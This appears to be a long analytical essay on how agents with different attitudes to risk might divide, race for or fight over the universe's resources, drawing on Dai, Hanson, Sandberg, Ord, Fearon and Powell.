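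As the stock of new resources grows, the chance of winning that a logarithmic agent needs before it will fight keeps rising towards 100%, because going from nothing new to half of a vast stock adds far more utility than going from half to 90%. For linear agents this threshold never passes 5/9, or about 56%. It rises with growth only because the old holding, which losers keep, becomes negligible by comparison. If losers forfeited their old holdings as well, a linear agent would need a 56% chance at any level of growth, while a logarithmic agent would never fight. Drexler's case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how fast marginal utility diminishes, especially when one side is stronger and expects to win, say, 80% of the time.

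Drexler has a reservation about logarithmic utility. It treats going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as just as important as going from $100 million to $200 million, since both are doublings, but most people living on $100,000 would care far more about the first. This helps his argument, because it means that 92% understates how sure of winning most people would need to be.

Drexler thinks the example shows both that the utility curve flattens faster than a logarithm and that how much people care about an outcome depends on what they already have when they consider it. A person who already has $100 million might care a good deal about doubling it. This is why Drexler stresses that the decision must in effect be a single step. A 1000-fold expansion is about 17 successive 1.5-fold expansions, and if agents with logarithmic utility decided on each one separately, the threshold would return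 to 41% every time. At 3.5% a year, the usual pace of world economic growth, the whole expansion would take two centuries. Drexler expects AI to make it possible much sooner, within the planning horizon of today's decision-makers.

Once the expansion is over, the agents are dividing a fixed stock again. The argument gives them a reason to agree on shares before the growth happens, but no reason to keep the agreement afterwards. It also has little force for agents that care about rank. If A cares only about owning more than B, and not about how much either of them has, a stock a thousand times larger leaves A no better off. Drexler accepts that the wish for status limits cooperation, though he thinks great wealth would ease the problem, because even those at the bottom could live very well. He regards the wish for power over others as a harder problem.

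### When agents would rather gamble

An agent whose utility is x², where x is its share of the stock, values a coin flip for everything at 0.5 and a certain half at 0.25, so it prefers the flip. If A and B both have this utility and hold half each, neither would give up the flip for a sure share below about 71%, and no division gives both that much. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*. When any number of risk-seeking agents hold equal shares of a fixed amount of wealth, they all prefer a lottery that gives each an equal chance of winning all of it. If the agents can randomise and nobody's holdings can fall below zero, every Pareto-efficient outcome is winner-takes-all. In a mixed group, the risk-seeking members still gamble among themselves, while the risk-averse members share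 what they have so that their holdings rise and fall together.

Two agents with unequal resources can use a weighted coin to decide who gets everything, as a commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests. Suppose each agent's utility is the square of its share. If A holds 60% and B holds 40%, a lottery that A wins 60% of the time raises A's expected utility from 0.36 to 0.6 and B's from 0.16 to 0.4.

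Increasing returns can have familiar causes. Lauzier and colleagues cite a large body of experiments in which most people take risks to avoid losses, and an agent with a very high target might regard anything short of it as a loss. A project that needs a minimum amount of resources has a similar effect, because a smaller amount is of little use.

Once the coin has been flipped, the loser of such a lottery has no reason to hand over everything it owns. If neither agent trusts the other to do so, war can serve as the lottery instead. For an agent with utility x², the fight in the first section, which destroyed 20% of the stock, has an expected utility of half of 0.8², or 0.32. That is worse than the coin flip but better than the 0.25 from keeping the peace.

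Steeper returns make agents still more reckless. In a story from *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an agent's utility doubles with each additional unit of resources. It owns the whole world except for one small house, whose occupant has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The agent attacks despite a 1 in 80 billion chance of success, because gaining the house would multiply its utility by an enormous factor. A commenter points out that both could have done better by drawing lots. The occupant could offer the agent a 1 in 7 billion chance of winning the house if it agrees to shut itself down and give back the world when it loses. The agent would prefer those odds to attacking, and the occupant would almost certainly end up with everything.

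Another commenter argues that agents like this should be rare among the powerful, since they keep staking everything until they lose. That seems right if they have plenty of opportunities to bet. But they need someone to bet against, and an agent that happened to win everything would have no reason to keep gambling.

### Pooling matter in a black hole

Increasing returns can also come from technology, and then a merger may be better than a coin flip. Suppose m units of matter, collected in one place, yield m² units of computation. If A and B each have half a unit of matter, they can produce 0.25 units of computation apiece. If they pool their matter, they can produce 1 unit and take half each. Agents whose utility is linear in computation value this as much as a coin flip for all the matter. Agents with diminishing returns to computation prefer the merger, because it gives them the same expected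 amount of computation without the risk. A merger doesn't help an agent whose increasing returns come from its tastes, if it wants to own everything itself.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term future, has raised a physical reason to think that value might grow as the square of mass. His argument depends on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in and can be counted in bits. The total entropy of the universe doesn't fall, so a computer that erases one bit must push at least one bit of entropy into something else, and eventually a civilisation may run out of places to put it. The remaining room, called negentropy, is the most entropy a system could have minus the amount it has now.

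The maximum entropy of ordinary matter is proportional to its mass. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, because its entropy is proportional to its surface area and its radius is proportional to its mass. Frampton, Hsu and colleagues (2008) use this to explain how black holes can account for most of the universe's entropy with a small fraction of its energy. Two black holes of mass 0.5 have a combined entropy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in suitable units, while a single one of mass 1 has an entropy of 1. A real merger loses some mass to gravitational waves, but Physics Van's *Does Heavy Baloney Violate the Second Law?* (2011), a question-and-answer page from the University of Illinois, says this loss is too small to stop the total entropy from rising.

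Dai's argument grew out of a mistaken proposal to use black holes as refrigerators, since they are extremely cold and erasing a bit takes less energy at a low temperature. Robin Hanson, the economist who later helped to develop the model of grabby civilisations, objected in a discussion called *the ultimate refrigerator* (Hanson 1997). If erasing bits in the cold really saved energy, someone could do it there, reverse the process somewhere hot and get energy from nothing, which is impossible. The scarce resource is negentropy, and Hanson thought that advanced civilisations would want black holes for that reason, because the entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. Dai (1998) accepted the correction.

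Hanson also pointed out that the process would be slow, because very little radiation flows into something so cold. Dai calculated the rates in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator* (Dai 1997). A shell at one degree above absolute zero, built around a black hole with the mass of the Sun, would send 6.2 watts into the hole and get rid of 6.5 × 10^23 bits a second. At that power, doubling the hole's mass would take about 10^39 years. A black hole with the mass of the Milky Way and a shell at a tenth of a degree would get rid of 10^21 times as many bits a second. Dai added that if the universe goes on cooling, a patient civilisation might do better to save its mass than to turn it into black holes.

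The square law also requires bringing the matter together. An agent that holds many isolated clusters can build a black hole in each but can't combine them, so its total is the sum of the squares for each cluster. If the clusters are about the same size, that total is proportional to the number of clusters, and the agent's utility is again linear in its resources. Increasing returns would therefore matter most to agents that share a cluster or can move galaxies together before expansion separates them.

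Agents that merge still have to divide what they produce. If Alice has 3 units of matter and Bob has 2, they can produce 9 and 4 alone, or 25 together. The Shapley value, a standard rule of division, gives each party the average amount it adds across all possible orders of joining. Alice adds 9 if she joins first and 21 if she joins second, so she gets 15 and Bob gets 10, which happens to match their shares of the matter. Together they produce 12 more units than they would separately, and their interests conflict only over how to split that gain.

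### Bounded and unbounded moral views

One argument for a ceiling on utility comes from gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The St Petersburg game, as *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* explains it, consists of flipping a coin until it lands heads and paying 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tails. The expected payout is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows without limit. An agent whose utility is linear in money should give up everything it has for one game. A player with logarithmic utility would value the game at just $2, but only because the prizes don't grow fast enough. If the prize is 2^(2^n) dollars, expected logarithmic utility is infinite too. For any utility function without a ceiling, someone can design a game like this, and agents that assign infinite value to many different gambles can no longer choose sensibly between them.

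The St Petersburg problem doesn't arise if the stock of resources is certain to be finite, because no gamble can yield more than the whole stock. But an agent should give some probability to an unbounded stock while nobody understands dark energy, so it still faces the problem. Even then, the argument supports only some ceiling on utility, however high. An agent that needed a hundred reachable universes to get halfway to its ceiling would avoid the problem and still compete for galaxies like an agent with linear utility.

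The case for a low ceiling rests on an intuition about gambles. If value grows linearly with resources, a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future across all the galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Many people find that conclusion fanatical. To avoid it, a utopia in one solar system has to have a good part of the value of the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a ceiling that matched our ethical intuitions would be low enough for a future civilisation to get close to it. In an illustrative table, they give the common-sense utopia 80% of the value of the best feasible future on bounded views and 0.01% on an unbounded one.

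They nevertheless doubt that low-ceiling views are correct, and Forethought describes several problems with them. Perhaps the most natural version puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. But the whole universe is probably enormous and full of other civilisations, so anything that happens in our part of it changes the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. Someone with this view would therefore bargain like an agent whose utility is linear in resources.

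A low ceiling on value can have its intended effect only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes. Such a view can favour one action over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. It also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. If the ceiling applies to good and bad separately and symmetrically, a single star system's worth of bad things can cancel most of the good in a civilisation of 10^22 stars. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the ceiling is applied, adding one small utopia to a future in which millions of galaxies of good and bad exactly cancel out makes that future mostly great, which also seems wrong.

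Counting good and bad separately would undermine the division that gives the common-sense majority the Milky Way and the utilitarians everything else. The majority could have its utopia in the Milky Way and still consider the future a failure if the utilitarians' 20 billion galaxies contained even one part in 10^22 of something it regarded as terrible.

The main argument for linearity is that distant things seem to matter independently. If a galaxy full of flourishing lives is good, it is hard to see why another one a billion light years away would make it less good. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a narrow range of moral views is easy to satisfy. However, their conclusion concerns which moral views are plausible, and agents may want things that have little to do with morality. A selfish person who wants a long and comfortable life is easy to satisfy whatever the right theory of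 value is.

### Why more agents might become linear

As people get richer, they may exhaust the uses of wealth whose value diminishes quickly. Suppose a person has utility ln c + z/1000, where c is what they spend on themselves and z is what they spend on some larger project. An extra unit adds 1/c if they spend it on themselves and 1/1000 if they spend it on the project, so they spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on the project. With 100 units, they behave like someone with purely logarithmic utility. With a million, they spend 99.9% on the project, and their utility rises linearly with their resources. A preference too weak to affect anyone's behaviour today could therefore determine how they use the resources of a galaxy.

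The larger project needn't be altruistic. Forethought gives examples of selfish or odd preferences that could be linear: living for 2,000 years in bliss instead of 1,000, having more blissful copies of oneself, collecting galaxies, or building ever more shrines to one's own image. As evidence that wealth doesn't reliably make people generous, it estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about the cosmic case, because even a billionaire has little compared with someone who owns a star. It is also of little use in judging whether preferences become linear, since people who keep and reinvest about 94% of their income clearly still want more of something.

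Reflection could have a similar effect. With help from superintelligent AI, people might become convinced that distant and future things matter as much as near ones, and so adopt linear views. They might equally refuse to reflect, or reject what their more reflective selves would conclude. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people are altruistic, then about 10 in N people with roughly linear preferences are altruistic. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of people have them. The other nine-tenths could be satisfied with relatively few resources, so the serious competition for resources would be within the remaining tenth.

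Other pressures could raise or lower the proportion. For example, competition might favour agents that want to expand, while AI developers might train their systems to be risk-averse.

If agents' utility becomes linear in resources as they grow wealthier, the timing of their bargain matters. The person with 100 units still strongly wants a comfortable life and only weakly wants galaxies, so they would agree to a division of the universe in exchange for a modest, certain gain. With a million units, that person already has the comfortable life, and the only thing left to offer them is more galaxies.

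## Racing for territory nobody holds yet

While some galaxies still have no owner, an agent that wants only more galaxies can try to reach them first instead of trading for them. If unowned galaxies go to whoever arrives first, an agent's share depends on how many resources it uses to get there compared with its rivals, and nobody gets those resources back. Racing doesn't make the galaxies any bigger, so it can only shrink the total that the agents end up with.

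### A contest for one galaxy

Wei Dai has used a small model to show how large the loss could be. Players A and B each own half of Galaxy 1. Galaxy 2 is the same size and belongs to nobody. Each player burns part of its half of Galaxy 1 on colonisation, and they split Galaxy 2 in proportion to what they burn. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

Economists call this kind of model a contest. Suppose B burns only 0.01. A's best reply is to burn 0.09, which wins it 90% of Galaxy 2. B's best reply to that is to burn 0.21, which wins it 70%. A's best reply is then just under 0.25, and once both burn 0.25, neither can gain by changing. Each has burned half of what it owned and won half of Galaxy 2, so each finishes with 0.75. If both had burned the same token amount, they would have split Galaxy 2 the same way and finished with almost 1 each. In total, they have burned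 a quarter of the two galaxies.

The figure of 0.25 is the point at which A no longer gains by burning more. Burning more raises A's share of Galaxy 2 at a rate of b/(a + b)² per unit, and once that rate falls below 1, A burns more than it gains. If a and b are equal, the rate is 1/(4a), which equals 1 when a is 0.25.

Both players have linear utility, but because racing shrinks the total, even they have a common interest in burning less.

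Dai's model assumes that a player who doubles its spending doubles its odds against its rival. We can relax this by adding an exponent, r. Let n equal players compete for a prize worth V, and let a player that spends e get a share equal to e^r divided by the sum of everyone's e^r. Dai's case is n = 2, V = 1 and r = 1. If r is 0.01, a player that spends twice as much as its only rival gets 50.2% of the prize, compared with 50% if it spends the same amount.

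If a player's share is s, a little extra spending raises it at a rate of r·s(1 − s)/e. When all n players spend the same, s is 1/n, and each stops when V times that rate equals 1. This gives

e = rV(n − 1)/n² for each player, and rV(n − 1)/n in total.

| Effect of spending | Burned by 2 players | Burned by 10 players |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 50% of the prize | 90% of the prize |
| r = 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
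| r = 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The number of players matters much less than r, since going from two players to infinitely many only doubles the loss. If r is greater than n/(n − 1), the formula no longer applies, because players would rather drop out than spend so much. In the extreme case, the highest spender takes everything, and equal rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

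The formula also assumes that the players own enough to burn that much. Ten players with a tenth of Galaxy 1 each have just enough. Each burns 0.09 out of 0.1 and finishes with 0.11, when it could have had 0.2. But if two players with half a galaxy each compete for ten galaxies with r = 1, each would like to burn 2.5 galaxies and has only 0.5. They burn everything they own, which is one galaxy out of the total of eleven. If the prize is all 20 billion reachable galaxies, they lose about one part in 20 billion.

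A single race for an enormous prize therefore wastes very little of the total, because the racers start with so little to burn. Heavy losses require a series of races in which the winners of each race burn what they have just won to compete in the next.

### Hanson's frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a series of this kind. In the model, space is a near-empty desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A colony begins when a "seed" lands at an oasis, grows by using the resources there, and eventually launches seeds of its own. Technology has stopped improving. An oasis belongs to the first seed that lands there, because nobody enforces property rights in oases that nobody has reached. Enforcing them would be very hard when the leading seeds travel at a large fraction of light speed.

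Colonies can choose how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far to send their seeds, and how well to protect them. Hanson assumes that colonies vary in these habits and pass them on to their descendants. After enough generations, the colonies at the frontier will be those whose habits carry them outwards fastest.

Suppose that one seed in 1,000 survives a hop of 10 light years, that the hop takes 20 years, and that a colony doubles its resources every 10 years, starting with enough for a single seed. After about 100 years it can build 1,000 seeds, of which one will survive on average. A colony that launched earlier would have less than one surviving descendant on average, so its line would tend to die out. A colony that waited 133 years could build 10,000 seeds and found ten new colonies on average. But its descendants would take 153 years to advance each 10 light years, compared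 with 120 for the descendants of a colony that launched at 100 years. After 100,000 years they would be about 1,800 light years behind, and would keep reaching places that were already occupied.

The general argument doesn't depend on those numbers. If colonies at the frontier could regularly leave more than one successor each, some could launch a little earlier, still leave at least one, and pull ahead. So the frontier is stable only when each oasis produces one successful new colony on average, however many seeds it launches. Deaths in the desert between oases cancel out the growth at them, and in the example 999 of every 1,000 seeds fail.

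Selection also favours colonies that devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the rate at which the desert destroys seeds would let one in a million survive, and halving it again would let one in a thousand survive. A frontier colony should therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on a seed if that halves the rate at which such seeds are destroyed.

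Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonies that fall behind the frontier still have the preferences that got their ancestors there, so they hurry to catch up and ignore any resource that takes too long to exploit. Because each oasis has limited resources and every flight carries some minimum risk, there is also an upper limit on the proportion of oases that colonists settle.

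The model was partly meant to explain why the sky looks untouched, and it predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier, so the destruction would be less complete than the comparison suggests. Slower settlers could use those resources later. By Hanson's calculation, a second wave from the same origin that moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the first wave's volume by any given date. Whether that is a large loss depends on how valuable the slow-burning resources are compared with the kindling.

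In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter about our descendants a million years from now, Hanson gives a less bleak picture of the regions behind the frontier. If colonists occasionally leave behind a few people who have given up on the race, those people can develop what remains of their oasis and spread to abandoned ones nearby. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving them, because doing so takes so little from the racers. A dead region could therefore fill with life fairly soon after the frontier passed.

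In the chapter, Hanson also acknowledges that his model depends on several assumptions. It assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably and rapidly crosses a million light years in one voyage, so the fastest way to travel far is to make many stops. It also assumes that resources used to launch seeds can't quickly be put to other uses, and that colonists vary enough, over enough generations, for selection to work. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions together will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. This modest claim concerns how colonists behave, not how much of the universe they destroy.

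### What extra mass can buy

Whether frontier colonists have to burn so much depends on how much advantage it gives them. Sandberg approached the question through the physics of fast travel. Suppose a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency. The probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Probes made from half the mass reach 87% of light speed, and probes made from a tenth of it reach 99.5%.

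A probe that has to stop at its destination also needs fuel for braking. Even with an ideal engine, it must set off with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to travel at 87% of light speed, and about 20 times to travel at 99.5%. The table combines the two requirements and shows how far behind a ray of light the probe would arrive after a journey of a million light years, ignoring the expansion of space.

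| Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass used per kilogram of payload | Delay behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 7.5 kg | 155,000 years |
| 99.5% | 200 kg | 5,000 years |
| 99.995% | 20,000 kg | 50 years |
| 99.99995% | 2 million kg | 6 months |

At these speeds, halving the delay takes roughly twice the resources. A single agent settling the universe would have little reason to go beyond the second row, since 5,000 years is very little compared with the billions of years for which it could use a galaxy. But in a race where the first arrival gets everything, a probe that is six months late is as useless as one that is 5,000 years late. Diminishing returns to speed therefore don't by themselves stop rivals from using more and more resources to arrive first.

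A maximum survivable speed for probes could stop them. A grain of dust hits a fast probe like a bomb, and interstellar gas irradiates the probe. By Sandberg's formula, a 30-gram probe made of something as strong as diamond could be destroyed by a 2.5-microgram grain at about 13% of light speed. Heavier probes can go faster, but they also heat up. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a probe of the same length with a very narrow front could go a little faster than 99.99%.

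Once both sides have reached the highest practical speed, putting more resources into speed gains them nothing. Reaching that speed also seems to take few resources on a cosmic scale. At 96% of light speed, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe. At the 99.995% in the table, sending a one-tonne payload to each of 10^22 stars would use about a tenth of the Sun's mass.

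In an open race below the speed limit between two groups that start at the same place and time, the richer group wins everywhere. It sends the same probes to the same targets and uses its extra mass to make them faster. The poorer group does much worse than in Dai's contest. If A owned 90% of Galaxy 1 and B owned 10%, then under Dai's formula B would burn everything it had and still win 32% of Galaxy 2. In Sandberg's race, B would win nothing, so it would have no reason to spend anything.

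The weaker group's best hope is to surprise the richer one by sending fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets. If the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win, so both sides have reason to hide their plans and choose some targets at random. Groups that expect better technology may prefer to wait rather than launch early, because over a billion light years, a gain of only a billionth of light speed makes up for a year's delay.

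A group can also overtake a richer rival by collecting more resources before it launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years, at 83% of light speed. The second group can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If it settles nearby systems and pools their resources before launching, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

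The 26-year lead in this example assumes that the second group can use its new resources immediately. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that putting them to use would take about 40 years, long enough for the first group to win. Over millions of light years, such a delay would hardly matter. The first group could also have avoided losing by claiming the nearby systems itself before launching towards the distant target.

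Sandberg concludes that fast settlement doesn't need to waste a significant share of the universe's resources, but he gives some exceptions. If each probe has only a small chance of surviving, the number needed rises exponentially with distance, so even a moderately dangerous journey can require an enormous fleet. Groups that have reached the speed limit might also launch huge numbers of unreliable probes, hoping that one arrives before a rival's. And agents might use resources early because they fear losing them. Sandberg estimates that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the cold far future, could reduce what agents get from them by a factor of 10^30.

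### The dispute over waste

Dai thinks Hanson's model makes space colonisation look like a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share because each gains by taking more of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued with Dai about this. Greenblatt's best guess is that agents would burn only a small fraction of their resources even if they never negotiated, because a tiny fraction is enough to send a vast number of probes at close to the maximum speed. He added that he wasn't very confident and hadn't looked into the question seriously.

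Dai objected that each further gain in speed needs much more energy. Another participant replied that extra speed eventually stops being useful, and that by the time settlers in the middle regions had landed and begun to collect much energy, the frontier would already be far away. Dai agreed about speed but argued that agents could still gain territory by sending more ships, including warships and escorts. He illustrated this with the two-galaxy contest.

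The contest can't settle the disagreement, because r = 1 is one of its assumptions. Greenblatt's guess is in effect that r is close to zero once everyone has sent a reasonable number of probes. If r were 0.01, Dai's two players would each burn half a percent of their holdings, a hundredth of what they burn when r = 1.

Toby Ord, who calculated the size of the reachable universe, used to think Hanson was probably right that settling the galaxy without coordination would squander most of its resources. After spending some time on the question, he lowered his credence to about 30%. He points out that Hanson never estimates what fraction would be lost, and that his papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, colonists might use up most of the starlight emitted during the race and leave everything else alone.

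A rough calculation supports Ord's example. A colony that used all the light of a Sun-like star for 1,000 years before moving on would use about a ten-millionth of the star's lifetime output. That light carries less than a ten-billionth of the star's mass. A frontier could thus use all the energy it had time to collect and still leave behind nearly everything of long-term value.

Ord gives several other reasons for doubt. Speed has steeply diminishing returns and makes shielding harder, and a star's long-term energy is hard to use up quickly. He also thinks settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, and that this would be more efficient than many short ones. Selection would then have too few generations to produce colonists who care only about expansion, although he thinks such selection is somewhat more of a concern for settlement between galaxies.

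Dai's case for heavy waste relies on different assumptions about the same quantities. Sending colony ships directly across the universe may be impractical, and each hop may cover at most about ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonists might also be able to convert a star's mass directly into energy, for instance by feeding it to small black holes and collecting their radiation. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of fuel, and new targets within range that they would have to reach before someone else did.

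Ord agrees that fights over newly settled systems could also cause waste, with each side sending more and more spacecraft, but he doesn't know whether that argument works. He thinks extreme waste is plausible enough to be well worth investigating, though people are still quite ignorant about the subject and nobody yet has a strong argument either way.

### What would settle the question

The number of hops makes a great difference. Suppose that agents settle a sphere of space in k hops of equal length, and that each region they settle burns a fraction φ of its matter, once, to claim the next region out. Only the outermost layer burns nothing. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the whole that gets burned is

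φ(1 − 1/k)³.

If every region burned all its matter (φ = 1), two hops would destroy 12.5% of the matter in the sphere and ten would destroy 73%. There are 20 billion galaxies within 16.5 billion light years, and neighbours are about 10 million light years apart on average, so Dai's maximum hop would be roughly 100 million light years. Reaching the edge would take about 170 hops and destroy 98% of the matter. But if each region burned only 1,000 years of starlight, the loss would be less than one part in 10 billion, however many hops there were.

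A decisive calculation would therefore have to establish how far a ship can travel in one hop and how much of a region's matter its owners can burn before the frontier moves out of reach. The distance depends on how dust, radiation and equipment failures limit long voyages. The amount of matter depends on how fast the owners can take a star apart and turn its mass into something useful. A method that took a million years might be excellent for a settled civilisation but too slow to be of any use to one racing for territory.

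It would also have to establish whether burning more would win anything, which is what r measures. Going faster probably stops helping at some limit, but sending more ships might keep helping. If the first small probe to land can quickly build defences that a later fleet can't break, extra ships add little once one is sure to arrive. If a landing site stays vulnerable for decades, the side with twice as many ships might well have twice the odds, and r would be close to 1. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with few resources, which limits the fighting to the period just after a landing, though nobody knows how long that period would be.

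Counting only fuel would miss some of the losses from racing. A racer that burned almost no fuel might still settle for poor sites, arm itself heavily or use its energy while the universe was too warm to use it efficiently. The mass a colony uses to launch ships, meanwhile, is a loss only to the extent that the colonists, or someone after them, could have used it for something else.

### Dividing the territory first

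Agents can avoid all these losses by agreeing who will own what before anyone sets out. In Dai's contest, two players who agree to split Galaxy 2 equally finish with almost one galaxy each instead of 0.75, because they burn only what they need to get there. Any split between 25:75 and 75:25 leaves both better off than racing. Within that range, a player that seems willing to race anyway may get the larger share.

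An agreed border also removes the reason to hurry, since the expansion of space puts territory out of reach very slowly. Owners with secure claims could send slower probes that use fewer resources, wait for better technology, and save most of their energy for the far future.

But the agreement would have to bind the players. If A burned nothing, B could take all of Galaxy 2 by secretly burning a tiny amount, so each side has a strong reason to cheat if it can get away with it. Announcing which territory each side wants doesn't remove that incentive, so each must either be unable to claim the other's share or expect to lose whatever it gained by doing so.

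Hanson thinks rules for colonists can be enforced only for a limited time. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating rapidly, richer and more advanced ships sent later can overrun anyone who breaks the rules and leaves early. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, the centre gradually loses its power to threaten or reward colonists at the frontier. Sandberg likewise warns that settlement could cause major waste if settlers lose contact before there are good ground rules. Placing an enforcer on every probe, as Forethought suggested, would have to happen during the same period.

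Some coordination might survive even without a general agreement. Hanson describes "threads", groups of related colonists who follow a shared path outwards, avoid targeting the same oases and keep outsiders away. Threads would waste less than colonists who competed with everyone, and could gradually take over more of the frontier. But they would still race other threads wherever they met.

Leaving anyone out of the agreement can also reduce its value to those who signed it. Suppose three equal players compete for a prize worth 1, with r = 1. Each burns 0.22 and wins a third, for a net gain of 0.11. If two of them merge and compete against the third, each side burns 0.25 and wins half. The merged players then gain 0.125 each, up only slightly from 0.11, while the outsider gains 0.25. Each player would therefore rather let the other two make the agreement. Similarly, if everyone descended from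 Earth made peace but expected to meet a rival civilisation that had never heard of their agreement, they would still burn resources racing that civilisation.

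## Fighting, threats and settlement over territory already held

An agreed border lasts only as long as neither side expects to gain by crossing it. Once every galaxy has an owner, an agent that wants more has to get it from another agent, and it might try force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that this choice is puzzling, because both sides know beforehand that war is destructive. They could both gain by agreeing to roughly the division that war would have produced, without fighting. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement.

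### What a war is worth to each side

Let A and B again divide a stock of size 1. A war at even odds that destroys nothing is equivalent to the coin flip in the first section. If both agents have linear utility, an equal split is the only division that leaves both indifferent between settling and fighting.

The fight that destroys 20% of the stock is worth 0.4 to a linear agent, so two such agents would both rather accept any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Square-root agents value the same fight as much as a guaranteed share of 0.2, so their bargaining range runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

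*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a more general version. If A wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the stock, A needs a share of at least p(1 − d) to keep the peace and B needs at least (1 − p)(1 − d), assuming both have linear utility. Together they need 1 − d, which leaves a bargaining range of width d, the fraction that war would destroy. The table gives the shares for A that both sides like at least as much as war.

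| Utility and destruction | Even odds | A wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, nothing destroyed | 0.5 only | 0.8 only |
| Linear, 20% destroyed | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Square root, nothing destroyed | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Square root, 20% destroyed | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.51 to 0.97 |

When A is stronger, it gets more without having to fight. Suppose that two linear agents each hold half and A would win 80% of the time. A will attack unless B gives it another 0.14 of the stock. B should agree, because it would keep 0.36 and could expect only 0.16 from a war. Powell points out that in models like this, an agent that knows how much would satisfy its rival always prefers to hand it over, however much that is. Peace in the model therefore doesn't protect existing borders, and a weak owner could lose most of its territory without a war.

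### Why they might fight anyway

Agents can fail to settle when they disagree about their chances of winning a fight. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the stock, and A and B, whose utility is linear in resources, each expect to win 80% of the time. Each then demands at least 0.64 of the stock, and the demands add up to 1.28. For linear agents, no division is acceptable to both once each puts its own chance of winning above 62.5%. Agents with square-root utility could each expect to win 79% of the time and still settle for half.

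Fearon follows the usual view in game theory that fully rational agents with the same information would agree about the odds of winning a fight. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't, such as how well its own weapons work. Telling the other side may not settle the disagreement, because a weak agent has good reason to claim that it is strong.

For example, B may have a 50% chance of winning a war (a strong B) or a 30% chance (a weak B), and only B knows which. A makes one final offer. If A offers 0.4, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.6. If A offers 0.24, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.76, but a strong B fights and A gets 0.4 on average. If A thinks there is more than a 56% chance that B is weak, the low offer is better for A on average, so A knowingly risks war. B's assurances that it is strong make no difference, because a weak B would say the same. Fearon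 proved a similar result for a game in which B's secret is how much it minds the losses from fighting. In that game, letting B talk first doesn't change the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random.

Fighting tends to reveal secrets like these. Powell thinks they are a better explanation of why wars start than of why they last, since after a few years each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Something else would have to explain why a war lasted a million years.

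Powell looks for the cause of fighting in the inability to make binding promises. In the simplest case, surprise attack, whoever strikes first wins with probability q, so a first strike is worth 0.8q of the stock to a linear agent. Once q is above 62.5%, this is more than half the stock, and no division can give both agents that much. Both would still prefer an equal split to a war at even odds, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't build trust here, because the victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate.

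Changes in relative strength create the same difficulty. If A's chance of winning is 50% now but will soon be 80%, A will then be able to insist on 0.64 of the stock, leaving B with 0.36. Attacking today is worth 0.4 to B, so B attacks. A would gladly promise to take less later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. A could also give B everything until the change happens, but that is worth very little if the change is close. If the agents are very patient, B gains by attacking when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects A to attack. If A gained the same strength in many small steps, B would lose less by waiting for each step than a war would destroy, and the two could stay at peace.

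Giving up territory can make the other side more likely to win a war. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. By Powell's calculation, a concession makes war certain if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20%. Few single concessions would shift the odds that much between agents that each held thousands of galaxies.

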